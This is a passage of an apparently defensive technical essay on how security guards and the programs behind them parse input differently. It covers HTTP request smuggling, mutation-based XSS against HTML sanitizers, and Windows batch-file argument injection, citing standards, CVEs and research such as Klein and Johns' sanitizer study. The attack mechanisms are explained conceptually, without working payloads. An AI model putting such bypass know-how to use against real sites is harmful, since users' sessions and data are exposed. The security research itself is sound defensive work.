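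IPv6, the newer version of IP, uses blocking. Since 2017 its standard has banned overlapping fragments and required receiving computers to discard the whole packet if it contains any. If every computer followed this rule, none would have to choose between old and new data. But Aubard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Di Paolo and colleagues in which none of the tested operating systems, including Linux, Windows and BSD systems, fully complied.

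## Web proxies that must reject or repair malformed requests

Large websites usually place a proxy in front of their servers. The proxy refuses some browser requests, answers others from stored copies and passes on the rest. It is a guard, and the server is the executor. Even if a network normalizer has removed every contradiction from the packets, the proxy and server can still read the text inside them differently. That text follows HTTP, the protocol of the web, and many proxies still use version 1.1 to send requests to servers. For several kinds of malformed message, *RFC 9112* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard for that version, specifies whether the recipient must reject the message, must repair it, or may do either.

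### How two programs lose track of a request

An HTTP/1.1 request begins with a line that gives the type of request and the address. Header lines follow, each with a name, a colon and a value. An empty line ends the headers, and a body, such as the contents of a form, may follow. Opening a new connection for every request would be slow, so a proxy often keeps a few connections to the server open and sends many users' requests down each, one after another. No marker separates the requests, so the server works out how long each body is and treats whatever follows as the next request.

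Two headers can give the length of a request's body. Content-Length gives it in bytes. Transfer-Encoding, when set to "chunked", means that the body comes in pieces, each sent with its size, and that a piece of size zero marks the end. Senders use chunking when they don't know the total length in advance.

Suppose a request has both Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding headers. Content-Length gives the body's length as 100 bytes, but the zero-sized chunk that marks the end of the body comes after 60 bytes.

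| | Proxy | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Header it goes by | Content-Length | Transfer-Encoding |
| Length of the body | 100 bytes | 60 bytes |
| The last 40 bytes | The end of the body | The start of another request |

The proxy has inspected one request, but the server has received one and the start of a second. Fielding and colleagues call this request smuggling, in which an attacker uses a difference in parsing to hide additional requests inside an apparently harmless one. The proxy might have refused the hidden request if it had inspected it.

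Other users can suffer too. The server may add the 40 bytes to the start of the next request on the connection, which can come from someone else. HTTP/1.1 has no identifier that links a response to its request, so the proxy matches them by order. One extra request can shift that order, and users then receive responses meant for other people.

### When the standard allows a repair

The standard treats some faults differently in requests and in responses.

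| Fault | In a request | In a response passing through a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Space between a header's name and its colon | Reject | Remove the space |
| Header value that continues on a second line | Reject, or replace the line break with spaces | Send an error instead, or replace the line break with spaces |
| Carriage return without a line feed | Treat that part as invalid, or replace the character with a space | The same |
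| Indented line before the first header | Reject, or drop the line | The same |
| Several different values for Content-Length | Reject and close the connection | Discard, send an error and close the connection to the server |
| Both Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding | Reject, or remove Content-Length before forwarding | Treat as an error, or remove Content-Length before forwarding |
| Transfer-Encoding that doesn't end in "chunked" | Reject and close the connection | Read until the server closes the connection |

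A carriage return and a line feed together end a line. If a carriage return appears alone, one program may end the line there while another keeps reading. A proxy can prevent this mismatch by replacing the carriage return with a space. Earlier versions of HTTP allowed a header value to run over two lines if the second was indented. A program that doesn't support this older format might misread the second line, which the proxy can prevent by joining the two lines.

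The recipient must repair both faults before it interprets the value or forwards the message. A proxy that follows this rule inspects the text it will send, unlike the filter that turned "ccatat" into "cat".

Rejecting the request protects the server as well as repairing it does, so the choice mostly affects old clients. Repair lets their requests through, while rejection stops them but can tell them what went wrong. Under the standard, the error message should preferably explain that folded lines are unacceptable.

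When a header has a space before the colon, a server must reject the message if it is a request, and a proxy must repair it if it is a response. Fielding and colleagues explain that differences in handling such spaces have caused security flaws, but they don't explain why the rule treats requests and responses differently. One plausible reason is that a client can correct its request and send it again, but a user can't correct a server's response, so rejecting it would only withhold the page.

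The rules for message length depend on whether the message has a single correct reading. If a message has several identical Content-Length values, a recipient may treat them as one, because every reader would arrive at the same length. If the values differ, the recipient must treat the message as an unrecoverable error. A request whose Transfer-Encoding doesn't end in "chunked" has no reliable length. A server can end a response of unknown length by closing the connection, but a client can't end a request that way, so a proxy has no correct length to use in a repair.

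Under the standard, a recipient should respond to a request whose first line is invalid, for example because the address contains a space, by returning an error or redirecting the client to a correctly written address. It should not correct the address itself and process the request, because an attacker may have malformed the line deliberately to get past security filters. After a redirect, the client sends the corrected request through all the filters, whereas a silent correction would not be checked by the filters that the request had already passed.

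Some well-formed requests need rewriting as well. A request to a proxy can name the website twice, once in the first line and once in a header called Host. The proxy must ignore the Host header it received and write a new one from the first line, so the two names agree whether or not the proxy detected a conflict.

### Why removing one length is not enough

Transfer-Encoding takes precedence over Content-Length because early programs sometimes sent both, using the chunks to mark the end of the body and an estimated Content-Length to drive a progress bar. The estimate could be wrong, so recipients had to rely on the chunks. Senders are no longer allowed to include both headers, but the order of precedence remains. A proxy that forwards a message with both must remove Content-Length first, because the next program may be too old to understand Transfer-Encoding.

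In July 2021, while the standard was still a draft, Nottingham (2021) told the working group that security researchers had found a deployment where smuggling seemed possible even if the programs followed the rules closely. The draft said only that a message with both headers "ought to be handled as an error". Nottingham asked whether the group could strengthen this wording, since a number of servers did not reject such requests.

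The removal rule has a limit that helps to explain the concern. It protects the programs behind the proxy, but not those in front. Imagine a chain of an old proxy, a new proxy and a server:

1. The old proxy knows only Content-Length. It takes all 100 bytes for the body and forwards them.
2. The new proxy goes by Transfer-Encoding and finds the end after 60 bytes. It removes Content-Length and passes the request on.
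3. The server agrees with the new proxy about the length.
4. The new proxy takes the other 40 bytes for another request. The old proxy never inspected them as one.

Although the repair at step 2 was correct, the attacker has still smuggled a request past the old proxy. To stop this, the new proxy has to discard the 40 bytes, which it can do by closing its connection to the old one. Tarreau proposed to the working group that a server may reject a request with both headers, but must in any case close the connection after processing it. The final standard adopted that position. It also requires a recipient to close the connection after an HTTP/1.0 message with Transfer-Encoding. That header did not exist in HTTP/1.0, so an older program has probably forwarded the message without correctly interpreting its length.

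### Why nginx stopped repairing

Until June 2021, nginx, a widely used web server and proxy, dropped the Content-Length header when a request also had Transfer-Encoding. Dounin (2021), in *Disabled requests with both Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding*, changed nginx to log the conflict and return an error instead. Dounin writes that clients have not been allowed to send such requests since Transfer-Encoding was introduced, and that nobody expects to see them in practice except in smuggling attempts. Dounin acknowledges that the standard strictly defines how to handle them, but concludes that "the most secure approach seems to reject them."

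The standard defines how nginx should handle the request, but other programs on the route may not follow it. If nginx rejects the request, later programs never receive it, so how they would have handled it doesn't matter. Rejection disrupts little legitimate traffic if Dounin is right that legitimate clients don't send both headers. By contrast, network normalizers could not reject packets with low TTLs without also blocking legitimate ones.

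Dounin gave no measurements, and at least one other developer still saw a use for the repair. In a message that Nottingham quoted, Greg Wilkins of the software company Webtide described a legacy mode in its server that accepts requests with both headers and uses the chunks to determine the body's length.

The nginx developers later extended the policy. Version 1.21.1, which Dounin (2021) announced in July in *nginx-1.21.1*, also rejects requests with spaces or control characters in a header's name. In August, *Disabled HTTP/1.0 requests with Transfer-Encoding* (Kandaurov, 2021) made nginx reject every HTTP/1.0 request with a Transfer-Encoding header, whether or not it also has a Content-Length header. *Upstream* (Dounin, 2022) then applied the ban on conflicting headers to responses from the servers behind nginx.

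### A repair that covered only one version

Netty, a library for building network programs in Java, kept the repair for almost five years longer. When a request had both headers, Netty read the body in chunks, but it removed Content-Length only if the request was labeled HTTP/1.1. HTTP/1.0 requests kept the header, according to the project's security advisory, which is reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-42581* (2026). A program behind Netty that relied on Content-Length would then find the end of the request in a different place than Netty did. OSV's *CVE-2026-42581* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the severity as medium, at 5.8 out of 10.

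GitLab's proxy, described earlier, failed to apply its rewriting rule because it misread the type of the request. Netty read both headers correctly and settled on one length, but it passed on a message that still contained the other length because the code that removed it ran for only one version of the protocol. A guard that patches a message has to anticipate every case in which the leftover text could matter. If Netty had instead always rebuilt the message with a single length header, taken from the length it had used, the result would not have depended on the version.

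A rejection rule with the same condition would have left the same gap, but a rejection rule is easier to widen. Kandaurov could make nginx reject all HTTP/1.0 requests with Transfer-Encoding without deciding which length was right in each. To repair them, nginx would have had to interpret each one correctly, and it would still have had to close the connection.

Instead of extending the removal to HTTP/1.0, Netty (2026) announced in May that the library would reject HTTP/1.1 requests with both Transfer-Encoding and Content-Length headers. The current code also refuses Transfer-Encoding in messages that declare an older HTTP version. A comment in the source code explains that the standard lets a server go by Transfer-Encoding only if it closes the connection after responding. Netty doesn't track which response belongs to which request, so it can remove Content-Length but can't guarantee that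 the connection will close at the right moment.

Rejection can break programs that relied on the old behaviour, and the release notes list it as a breaking change. Netty's *Class HttpDecoderConfig*, the documentation for the relevant settings, describes how to go back to removing Content-Length. This reopens the old gap, because the removal still applies only to HTTP/1.1.

Servers can also be too lenient with malformed requests. Some old clients sent an extra line break after a request, so the standard advises servers to ignore at least one empty line before the next request. Netty skipped all whitespace and control characters at that point. This can confuse the boundaries between requests, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-50020* (2026), and Netty fixed it in June 2026. Netty had already fixed a smuggling flaw in how it parsed chunks in March. Its May release fixed another in how it handled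 malformed Transfer-Encoding headers, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-42585* (2026). That makes at least four smuggling flaws in Netty within about three months.

### Whether to repair HTTP/1.1 or replace it

Kettle had predicted such a run of fixes in 2025, in *HTTP/1.1 must die*. He directs research at PortSwigger, which makes tools for testing website security. The paper argues that six years of fixes to individual programs have hidden request smuggling without ending it. Requests follow one another with no separator, and HTTP/1.1 offers several ways to state their length, so a tiny bug in one parser can have critical consequences. Many defences look for patterns of known attacks, which defeats the usual tests for the flaw but leaves parsers disagreeing about where a request ends.

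Kettle's evidence comes from live systems. One flaw in the infrastructure of Cloudflare, which runs proxies for other companies' websites, exposed more than 24 million sites. Cloudflare patched it within hours of the report. Its competitor Akamai took 65 days to fully resolve another flaw after Kettle contacted the company. Companies paid slightly more than $350,000 in rewards for the flaws that Kettle and several collaborators reported.

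Kettle agrees that strict validation or normalization at the proxy would help, but thinks operators are too afraid of breaking old clients to use it. For example, Amazon's load balancer, a proxy that spreads requests over several servers, failed to recognize some malformed headers and passed them on to servers that did recognize them. Amazon already knew about this but kept the default because old clients send malformed requests. Customers can make the load balancer stricter by changing two settings. Forwarding the original text without blocking or repairing it keeps old clients working, but lets the server act on a header that the proxy did not recognize.

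Kettle recommends that proxies use HTTP/2 to communicate with servers. HTTP/2 is a binary format with unambiguous message lengths. It is more complex than HTTP/1.1, and Kettle expects implementations to have bugs, but fewer of those bugs should let an attacker hide a request. Browsers can keep using HTTP/1.1 to reach the proxy, since different users rarely share those connections.

Whether rewriting a request makes it safer depends partly on the format the proxy converts it to. Many proxies accept HTTP/2 from browsers and convert the requests to HTTP/1.1, which the server can misinterpret. According to Kettle, this is more dangerous than using HTTP/1.1 throughout, because the conversion adds another way of stating the request's length, which can conflict with the others. When Kettle wrote the paper, several large vendors, including Akamai and Fastly, did not yet support HTTP/2 between the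 proxy and the server.

Amos Jeffries, a developer of the proxy Squid, answered a user's question about the paper on the project's mailing list (Jeffries, 2025, *What about http 1 must die?*). Jeffries called the paper a list of theoretical flaws that might occur if one of the programs is badly designed, and pointed out that correct implementations of the standard avoid a number of them. For example, a Content-Length header split across two lines causes no conflict if the recipient either joins the lines before processing the headers or rejects the message. Jeffries wrote that Squid parses strictly, and that its lenient mode tolerates broken input only where it can fix the fault without causing further problems and with essentially no change in behaviour.

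"Theoretical" understates flaws that Kettle and others demonstrated on working websites. But Jeffries is right about folded lines, because both permitted responses leave the server with only one way to read the request. A rule for repairing or rejecting malformed requests doesn't help with all of Kettle's cases, because some of them began with a valid header, which a client uses to ask the server for permission before sending a body. Certain proxies forwarded the header and then failed to account for the body still to come.

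Jeffries and Kettle disagree more about HTTP/1.1's past than its future. Jeffries would not yet say that HTTP/1.1 must die, but thought the time to stop sending it was "fast approaching". Netty's recent record supports Kettle's doubt that developers will find every faulty case one at a time, although one library can't show how common such flaws are elsewhere. Moving to HTTP/2 would settle where a request ends, but it wouldn't stop a proxy and server from interpreting the request's headers differently, as GitLab's did.

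## HTML sanitizers and the browsers that read their output

Even if a proxy and a server agree about every request, the page that the server sends back may contain text from a stranger. Web pages use HTML, which marks the parts of a text with tags, such as `<b>` to start bold type and `</b>` to end it. A page can also contain scripts, which are programs that run in the browser with access to the user's session on the site. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets a script into a page that other people open and can then read their data or act in their name. To prevent this, many sites pass untrusted HTML through a sanitizer, which is the guard in this case, with the reader's browser as the executor.

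### Why sites accept markup from strangers

A site can stop all outside markup from taking effect, without blocking any text, by encoding the text. Encoding replaces each character that has a special function in HTML with a code that displays the character, so `<` becomes `&lt;`. The reader then sees `<b>Monday</b>` instead of a bold "Monday". An encoder replaces these characters wherever they occur, so it doesn't need to work out which tags they form. Klein and Johns (2024), in *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time*, consider encoding reliable for text in the ordinary body of a page and recommend it wherever users shouldn't be able to influence the markup.

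Some sites need to keep HTML markup. *mXSS Attacks* (Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues, 2013) gives webmail and shared document editing as typical examples. Many senders format their e-mails in HTML, so encoding would turn a newsletter into a page of visible tags. Blocking every e-mail that contains HTML would lose the newsletter altogether, and the recipient can't correct the e-mail. Sites that display formatted chatbot replies face the same choice.

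A sanitizer keeps the harmless markup and removes the rest, usually in these steps:

1. It parses the text into a tree, in which each element contains the elements and text inside it.
2. It goes through the tree and removes whatever the site doesn't allow.
3. It serializes the remaining tree into new HTML text.
4. The browser parses this text into a tree of its own and displays the result.

Take a webmail service that allows text formatting but no pictures, because loading a picture can tell the sender that someone has opened the message. The sanitizer might build this tree:

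- message
  - paragraph
    - text: "Meet on"
    - bold
      - text: "Monday"
  - picture (the sanitizer removes this)

The sanitizer then writes `<p>Meet on <b>Monday</b></p>`, adding the closing `</b>` if the sender left it out. This is a rebuild, although the sanitizer copies the words from the original. It is safe only if the browser parses the new text into the same tree the sanitizer wrote it from.

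### Why the browser can build a different tree

Browsers repair faulty HTML as they parse it. In the 1990s many people wrote web pages without knowing the rules well, so browser makers had their programs tolerate mistakes. In *HTML Violations and Where to Find Them*, Hantke and Stock (2022) checked archived pages from more than 23,000 popular domains for violations that matter to security. More than 68% of the domains still had at least one. Browsers can't simply become strict while so many sites rely on repairs, and a guard that refused all invalid HTML would probably refuse a lot of harmless material too.

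A repair can move parts of the page. If a paragraph stands directly inside a table, where HTML doesn't allow one, the browser moves it in front of the table. (These trees omit a level that browsers add between a table and its rows.)

As the sender wrote it:

- message
  - table
    - paragraph: "Bring lunch"
    - row
      - cell: "Monday"

As the browser builds it:

- message
  - paragraph: "Bring lunch"
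  - table
    - row
      - cell: "Monday"

A sanitizer without this rule works on the first tree while the reader sees the second. The standard's parsing chapter, WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, has separate sections on markup in tables and on tags that close in the wrong order. (WHATWG is the group that maintains the HTML standard.)

The meaning of a tag also depends on where it appears. HTML treats the contents of some elements as plain text, so a tag inside them is not parsed as a tag. For `noscript`, this happens only when the browser has scripting turned on. Browsers also parse a complete document differently from a fragment that a script inserts into an existing page. A sanitizer on a server usually has no information about where in the page its output will go or which browser will parse it.

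Formulas and graphics add a further difficulty. HTML pages can include them in MathML and SVG, languages that have their own parsing rules but share some tag names with HTML. Certain HTML tags also end a formula or graphic automatically. In an example much like one from Klein and Johns, a message contains a formula, a box inside the formula and a picture tag inside the box. In ordinary HTML this kind of box contains only text, and the sanitizer wrongly applies that rule inside the formula too.

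The sanitizer's tree:

- message
  - formula
    - box
      - text that happens to spell a picture tag

The browser's tree:

- message
  - formula
    - box
  - picture

The sanitizer finds no picture to remove and copies the text unchanged. The reader's browser gives the box no special meaning inside a formula, so the picture tag ends the formula and the browser loads the picture that the site had forbidden.

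Using the browser's own parser in the sanitizer would prevent this mistake, but it wouldn't make the rebuild safe in every case. In a discussion of the standard for these trees, van Kesteren (2021) pointed out that some trees change when a program serializes them and parses the result. The HTML standard also warns of this. The browser parses the serializer's output, so the serializer has to be right as well.

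### How browsers turned safe text into scripts

The first known attacks of this kind worked even when the sanitizer made no mistake. In 2006 a user reported an oddity in a browser's print preview, and a researcher named Hasegawa worked out its cause the following year. When the browser wrote its tree out as text, it changed the quotation marks around certain values, so part of a harmless value could become markup.

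Heiderich and colleagues showed that this bug, which had looked isolated and easy to fix, belonged to a larger class they named mutation-based XSS. They described seven kinds, six of them new, and found that all three major browser families of the time were vulnerable. The browsers rewrote HTML internally, mostly to save work. Internet Explorer 8, for example, dropped empty attributes, put tag names in capitals and replaced character codes with the characters themselves. Most such changes were harmless, but some turned a value into a script.

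In webmail, the attack could begin with a message that passed the server's sanitizer and displayed safely in the browser. When the recipient clicked "Reply", the webmail page copied the message into the new e-mail. To do this, the browser serialized the message and parsed it again, and the second parse produced a tree that contained a script.

Blocking the text on the server wasn't a good solution, because the text was harmless when it arrived and a filter strict enough to catch it would have broken many web applications. Heiderich and colleagues therefore focused on persuading browser makers to change how browsers rewrote HTML, and several of their reports led to changes.

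### Twelve million fragments and eleven sanitizers

Klein and Johns studied the later form of the problem, in which the sanitizer parses the HTML first and the browser then parses the sanitizer's output. They wrote a program, MutaGen, to generate hard-to-parse HTML. They drew on the HTML standard and earlier flaws to choose 47 tags with complicated rules, such as those that may appear only in certain places, may appear only once, or switch the parser to the rules for formulas or graphics. They also included common mistakes, such as malformed comments.

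Each fragment began as one of three simple pieces of script-running HTML that any sanitizer ought to recognize. The script only reported that it had run. MutaGen then applied up to 25 random changes of 23 kinds, such as putting another tag in front, placing everything so far inside an attribute value of another element, or encoding it. After discarding duplicates, the program had produced 12 million fragments.

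The test covered 11 sanitizers for JavaScript, PHP, Ruby, Java and Microsoft's .NET. Each sanitizer cleaned every fragment with its default settings and, where possible, with lenient settings that allowed all the tags in the test. If the output still contained the script's text, Klein and Johns loaded it in Chromium (the basis of Chrome), Firefox and WebKit (the basis of Safari), as a document and as an inserted fragment. The run took two weeks on a 64-core server.

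They also measured how similar the sanitizers' trees were to the browsers'. They listed every path from the top of each tree to an end point, then divided the number of paths the two trees shared by the number of distinct paths across both. Identical trees score 1. In the table example above, each tree has two paths, and the trees share only the one that leads to "Monday". That is one of three distinct paths, so the similarity is 1/3.

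| Sanitizer | Similarity to Chromium's tree | Fragments that ran a script, default settings | Fragments that ran a script, lenient settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanitizer | | 855,290 | |
| rgrove/sanitize | 0.94 | 0 | 2,178 |
| HtmlSanitizer | 0.90 | 0 | 966 |
| DOMPurify with an older parser | 0.88 | 31 | 154 |
| DOMPurify with a newer parser | 0.87 | 0 | 341 |
| AntiSamy | 0.58 | 7 | 2,116 |
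| Typo3 html-sanitizer | 0.52 | 4,754 | 52,214 |
| JSoup | 0.51 | 0 | 13,265 |
| google-caja-sanitizer | 0.50 | 5,354 | not available |
| sanitize-html | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| sanitizer | 0.36 | 4,971 | not available |
| loofah | 0.22 | 0 | not available |
| HtmlRuleSanitizer | 0.15 | 5,080 | 34,384 |

Scripts got past nine of the 11 sanitizers, six of them with default settings. Only sanitize-html and loofah blocked them all. Lenient settings are a fair test because sites often have to allow extra tags, and most of the flaws required only one or two.

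Even the worst result with default settings is less than 1% of the number without a sanitizer. Still, an attacker needs only one fragment that works. MutaGen deliberately generated difficult HTML, so the numbers don't measure how often a sanitizer fails on ordinary messages.

Klein's slides for a talk also titled *Parse Me Baby One More Time* describe a flaw in HotCRP, a working site that manages paper submissions for scientific conferences. HotCRP's sanitizer treated a certain kind of section as one harmless block, but browsers ended that section earlier and read the rest as markup. On a test conference, Klein showed that an attacker could have used this to record the names and passwords of people logging in.

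One flaw was in Firefox, whose parser for inserted fragments stayed in graphics mode at tags where the standard requires it to leave. This allowed an attack past HtmlSanitizer. Even a sanitizer that followed the standard perfectly would have left Firefox users at risk. A workaround in the sanitizer would have spoiled its output for users of other browsers, so it was unclear who should fix the problem. Klein and Johns reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which had not resolved it when they published. By then, the maintainers of most of the actively developed sanitizers had fixed the flaws in their own code.

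### Why a poor parser could still be safe

The two sanitizers that let nothing through, sanitize-html and loofah, had some of the least accurate parsers, while rgrove/sanitize had the most accurate one and failed with lenient settings. When writing their output, both sanitize-html and loofah encoded everything they had read as text and left existing encoding in place. If such a sanitizer wrongly parses a picture tag as text, it writes the tag with `&lt;` in place of `<`, and the browser displays the characters instead of loading a picture.

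Klein and Johns list 16 flaws, not counting those in two abandoned libraries, and estimate that consistently encoding text and values would have prevented 14 of them. But they tested the two successful sanitizers under somewhat easier conditions. Loofah has no lenient settings, and for sanitize-html they left off an option, with "vulnerable" in its name, that developers must set to allow some of the riskiest tags.

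A sanitizer can misread its input and still be sound, as the theory of rebuilding guards predicts. But none of the 11 sanitizers was fully transparent, because all of them misparsed some fragments and so removed or damaged harmless content. According to Klein, the average similarity to the browsers' trees was below 60%.

By default, rgrove/sanitize removes all formulas and graphics, which it openly doesn't support, but it often misidentifies where they end and deletes ordinary HTML along with them. Sanitizers also differ in how much they delete by design. If someone puts markup inside a text box, DOMPurify encodes the markup, whereas sanitize-html deletes the contents of the box. Both approaches are safe, but sanitize-html also deletes harmless contents.

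### When cleaning made text dangerous

Without a sanitizer, about 11.1 million of the 12 million fragments ran no script in any of the browsers. But 19,843 of these ran a script after at least one sanitizer had cleaned them. For those 19,843, rebuilding the fragment was worse than passing it on unchanged.

A sanitizer can turn harmless text into an attack if it decodes the text and doesn't encode it again. Someone explaining HTML in a comment might write `&lt;b&gt;` so that readers see the tag itself. The sanitizer's parser decodes this into the characters `<b>` and correctly stores them as text. If the serializer then writes those characters without encoding them, the browser treats them as a real tag and shows the rest of the comment in bold. If the comment had contained an encoded script instead, the browser would run it.

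DOMPurify had this flaw under particular conditions when it ran on a server with version 19 of jsdom, the separate parser its manual recommends. DOMPurify treated the encoded tag as harmless text, but jsdom decoded it while serializing. Like the "ccatat" filter, DOMPurify created what it was supposed to remove, although it rebuilt its output instead of patching the original. Encoding the whole comment would have avoided the problem, because the reader would have seen the codes.

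The jsdom developers released a fix in version 20 before Klein and Johns could report the error. But updating DOMPurify didn't update jsdom, so site operators had to know to update both. Klein and Johns found the vulnerable combination in projects from Mozilla and the software company Grafana Labs, which then replaced it.

### Inserting the tree without writing it out

Browsers now have a built-in sanitizer that avoids the second parse. *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* (Braun, 2025) explains this design. Braun, one of the sanitizer's developers, first wanted a function that would take HTML text and return clean HTML text, as DOMPurify normally does, but that version never shipped. A page would have inserted the result, and the browser would have parsed it again under the rules for the place where it was inserted. The first parse would have had no information about that place.

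A page's script calls the Sanitizer API's setHTML function on the element that will receive the HTML. The browser parses the HTML once, by the rules for that element, removes forbidden parts, and inserts the cleaned tree directly into the page. The function returns no text, so the script can't use the result in the wrong place by mistake.

Here the guard passes its parsed structure to the executor. WHATWG's *Dynamic markup insertion*, the chapter of the HTML standard that defines the API, requires setHTML to remove all markup that can run scripts, whatever settings the site chooses. The API has no function that takes text and returns a cleaned version as text. A script can still ask the browser to serialize the cleaned tree, but the standard strongly discourages parsing that text again and requires developers to treat it as untrusted and sanitize it again. DOMPurify can also return a tree,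 but few sites use this option, according to Searchlight Cyber's *Two Bypasses for Chrome's Sanitizer API* (2026).

Firefox was the first browser to ship the standardized version of the Sanitizer API, in Firefox 148, according to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*. WebDX's *Sanitizer API*, a guide to browser features, dates that release to 24 February 2026. Chrome and Edge have supported the API since version 146, according to the table in web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API*. As of August 2026, that table listed Safari as not supporting it, so sites still needed another sanitizer for Safari users.

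A browser that parses HTML only once may still parse parts of it again, such as web addresses, which have their own rules. Searchlight Cyber describes a flaw in Chrome 146 that arose this way. The sanitizer parsed the address to which a form would send its data, found it invalid and left it in place. When the user submitted the form, Chrome rewrote the address and parsed it again, and this time it was valid and could run a script. The sanitizer now recognizes dangerous types of address even if the rest of the address is invalid.

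A second flaw arose because the sanitizer compared a name in a graphic with a fixed list, while Chrome's graphics code parsed the name and accepted a variant. The fix made the sanitizer use the graphics code's parser. Chrome 147, released on 7 April 2026, contains both fixes.

### What servers can do

The Sanitizer API works only inside the browser. Hong, a software developer, objected that cleaning untrusted HTML is arguably more common on servers, which store users' text and send it out again. A simple function that takes text and returns cleaned text would have replaced many packages, each with a parser that may differ from the browser's. But such a function would reintroduce the second parse. A server has to send its page as text, which any browser might then parse.

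Klein and Johns conclude that nobody can build a server-side sanitizer that is both secure and accurate, because the server lacks the information to parse HTML exactly as the browser will. Their results suggest that a secure but inaccurate one may be possible, if it encodes text consistently and sites can accept some damage to harmless markup. Even sanitize-html and loofah may have undiscovered flaws, and later changes to HTML could introduce new ones. Browsers update automatically, but someone has to update a sanitizer on a server. In 2023 the maintainer of Bleach, an HTML sanitizer for Python, stopped developing it because it relied on an HTML parser that nobody maintained any longer.

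As a second defence, Klein and Johns recommend a Content Security Policy, which the server sends with the page to tell the browser which scripts it may run. The server can mark its own scripts with a random code and have the browser refuse any script without it. If a script gets past the sanitizer because the browser parses the HTML differently, the browser still blocks it. Many sites have trouble using a strict policy because advertising and other outside code often depends on scripts that the policy would block.

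## Quoting arguments for Windows batch files

An HTML sanitizer has to parse untrusted text before it can write a clean version. A program that starts another program has an easier task, because it already has the arguments as a list and only has to write them out. A guard checking an AI agent's shell command has no such list. On Windows, even writing out the arguments can go wrong.

Suppose a calendar service runs a separate program to print notices and passes it the title and day of each event as arguments. On Unix systems such as Linux, the program receives the arguments as separate strings, but on Windows it receives a single string, the command line, and has to split it. If the title comes from a stranger, the library function that writes the command line is the guard, and the software that reads it is the executor.

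### How a program splits its command line

Most Windows programs split the command line by the same convention. Spaces separate arguments, and quotation marks enclose an argument that contains spaces. If an argument contains a quotation mark, the sender puts a backslash before that mark. Quoting, or escaping, means adding these characters so that the receiving program treats special characters as ordinary text.

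Here the calendar service wants to pass two arguments, the title *The "open door" talk* and the day *Monday*:

| Method | Command line after the program's name | Arguments the program finds |
|---|---|---|
| No quoting | `The "open door" talk Monday` | *The*, *open door*, *talk*, *Monday* |
| Quotation marks around the title | `"The "open door" talk" Monday` | *The open*, *door talk*, *Monday* |
| Backslashes as well | `"The \"open door\" talk" Monday` | *The "open door" talk*, *Monday* |

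Microsoft's 2011 blog post *Everyone quotes command line arguments the wrong way* says that many popular programs stop at the second method because their developers test only simple arguments. The third method can pass any argument without losing information, as long as the receiving program follows the convention.

The interpreter cmd.exe runs batch files, which contain lists of commands and have names ending in .bat or .cmd. According to Microsoft, cmd.exe has no concept of separate arguments and works on whole lines of text. For example, it replaces the names of variables with their values and splits a line into several commands at certain characters. Quotation marks prevent most of these changes. But cmd.exe treats a backslash as an ordinary character, so in the last row of the table it takes the quotation mark before "open" as the end of the quoted part. If a stranger chose the title,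 cmd.exe may run some of the text after that mark as a command.

When a program asks Windows to run a batch file, Windows silently starts cmd.exe to do it, and developers may not realize this. In *BatBadBut*, RyotaK (2024) reported that the libraries of several programming languages had overlooked this and quoted arguments by the usual convention. In some languages, a developer who omits a program's file extension may accidentally run a batch file of the same name. RyotaK advises writing the full name, including .exe, and stresses that the flaw doesn't affect most applications, since it requires the application to run a batch file with an argument that an attacker controls.

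CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, said that Microsoft had identified the issue in 2011 and that it was still a problem.

### Why Rust could not quote everything

Rust's standard library guaranteed that arguments would be passed unchanged, without any shell evaluating them. On 9 April 2024, Albini (2024) announced in *CVE-2024-24576* that this guarantee had failed for batch files. The library's existing special rules for batch files were not thorough enough. It put quotation marks around any argument that contained one of 22 listed characters, then escaped quotation marks inside the argument with backslashes, as it did for any other program.

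Switching to cmd.exe's rules doesn't fully solve the problem, because those rules conflict. RyotaK found that a space can't be escaped properly outside quotation marks, while a percent sign, which marks the name of a variable, can't be escaped properly inside them. An argument such as "20% off lunch" contains both spaces and a percent sign. Cmd.exe also fills in variables before any other parsing, so the text can change before the quotation marks are parsed.

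Albini writes that the Rust team found no solution that would escape arguments correctly in all cases. Instead, the library now quotes an argument if it can do so safely and otherwise returns an error without starting the batch file. The code change, Rust's *Auto merge of #123681* (2024), handles each argument as follows:

1. If the argument contains a line break, return an error, because cmd.exe may cut the arguments short there.
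2. Put the argument in quotation marks if it contains any symbol from the basic ASCII character set that is not on a list of 12 harmless ones.
3. Double every quotation mark inside the argument instead of putting a backslash before it.
4. Before each percent sign, insert a reference to a variable that produces no text. This keeps cmd.exe from reading the following characters as a variable's name, and the reference itself disappears.

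The second step replaces a list of dangerous characters with a list of safe ones. If the developers forget a safe character, the library adds unnecessary quotation marks, whereas forgetting a dangerous character in the old list could leave it unquoted. The fourth step depends on a feature of cmd.exe that is turned off on some computers, so the library turns it on every time.

The tests for the fix send 31 lists of arguments through three batch files to a program that returns what it received, and each list must come back unchanged. Two more tests check that line breaks produce an error. A rebuilding guard needs the executor to recover the intended action from every text the guard may write. The Rust team tested this on a sample and excluded the arguments for which it could not ensure this. The tests can't cover every batch file, since others may process their arguments differently.

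### What the refusals cost

According to NVD, the American government's database of software flaws, the new rules err on the conservative side and could reject valid arguments. For instance, Rust won't pass a valid postal address to a batch file if the address is on two lines.

RyotaK recommends that programmers who have to do their own escaping delete line breaks. The batch file then runs, but an address with "12 Mill Lane" on one line and "Leeds" on the next becomes "12 Mill LaneLeeds". This is a small flaw on a printed notice, but if the argument is a search term or the key to a record, the batch file may find the wrong thing without anyone noticing. Deleting characters would also break Rust's guarantee that it passes arguments unchanged. Returning an error preserves that guarantee and lets the calling program prompt for a one-line address.

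These refusals probably cause little disruption. In an ordinary argument, the new code refuses only line breaks and the null character, which the library refuses for every program. A later version of Rust's code refuses the same characters. However, according to the documentation, the set of refused characters may change between releases, so an update could produce errors for arguments that used to work.

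Refusing every special character would block many more legitimate arguments. Rust's documentation includes an example for programmers who bypass the library's quoting and write the command line themselves. The example accepts a user name only if every character is a letter or a digit, which excludes O'Brien, Anne-Marie and anyone who enters a first and last name. The library's own quoting can pass all of these names. The main benefit of rewriting where possible and refusing otherwise is that the guard rejects only the few arguments it can't write safely.

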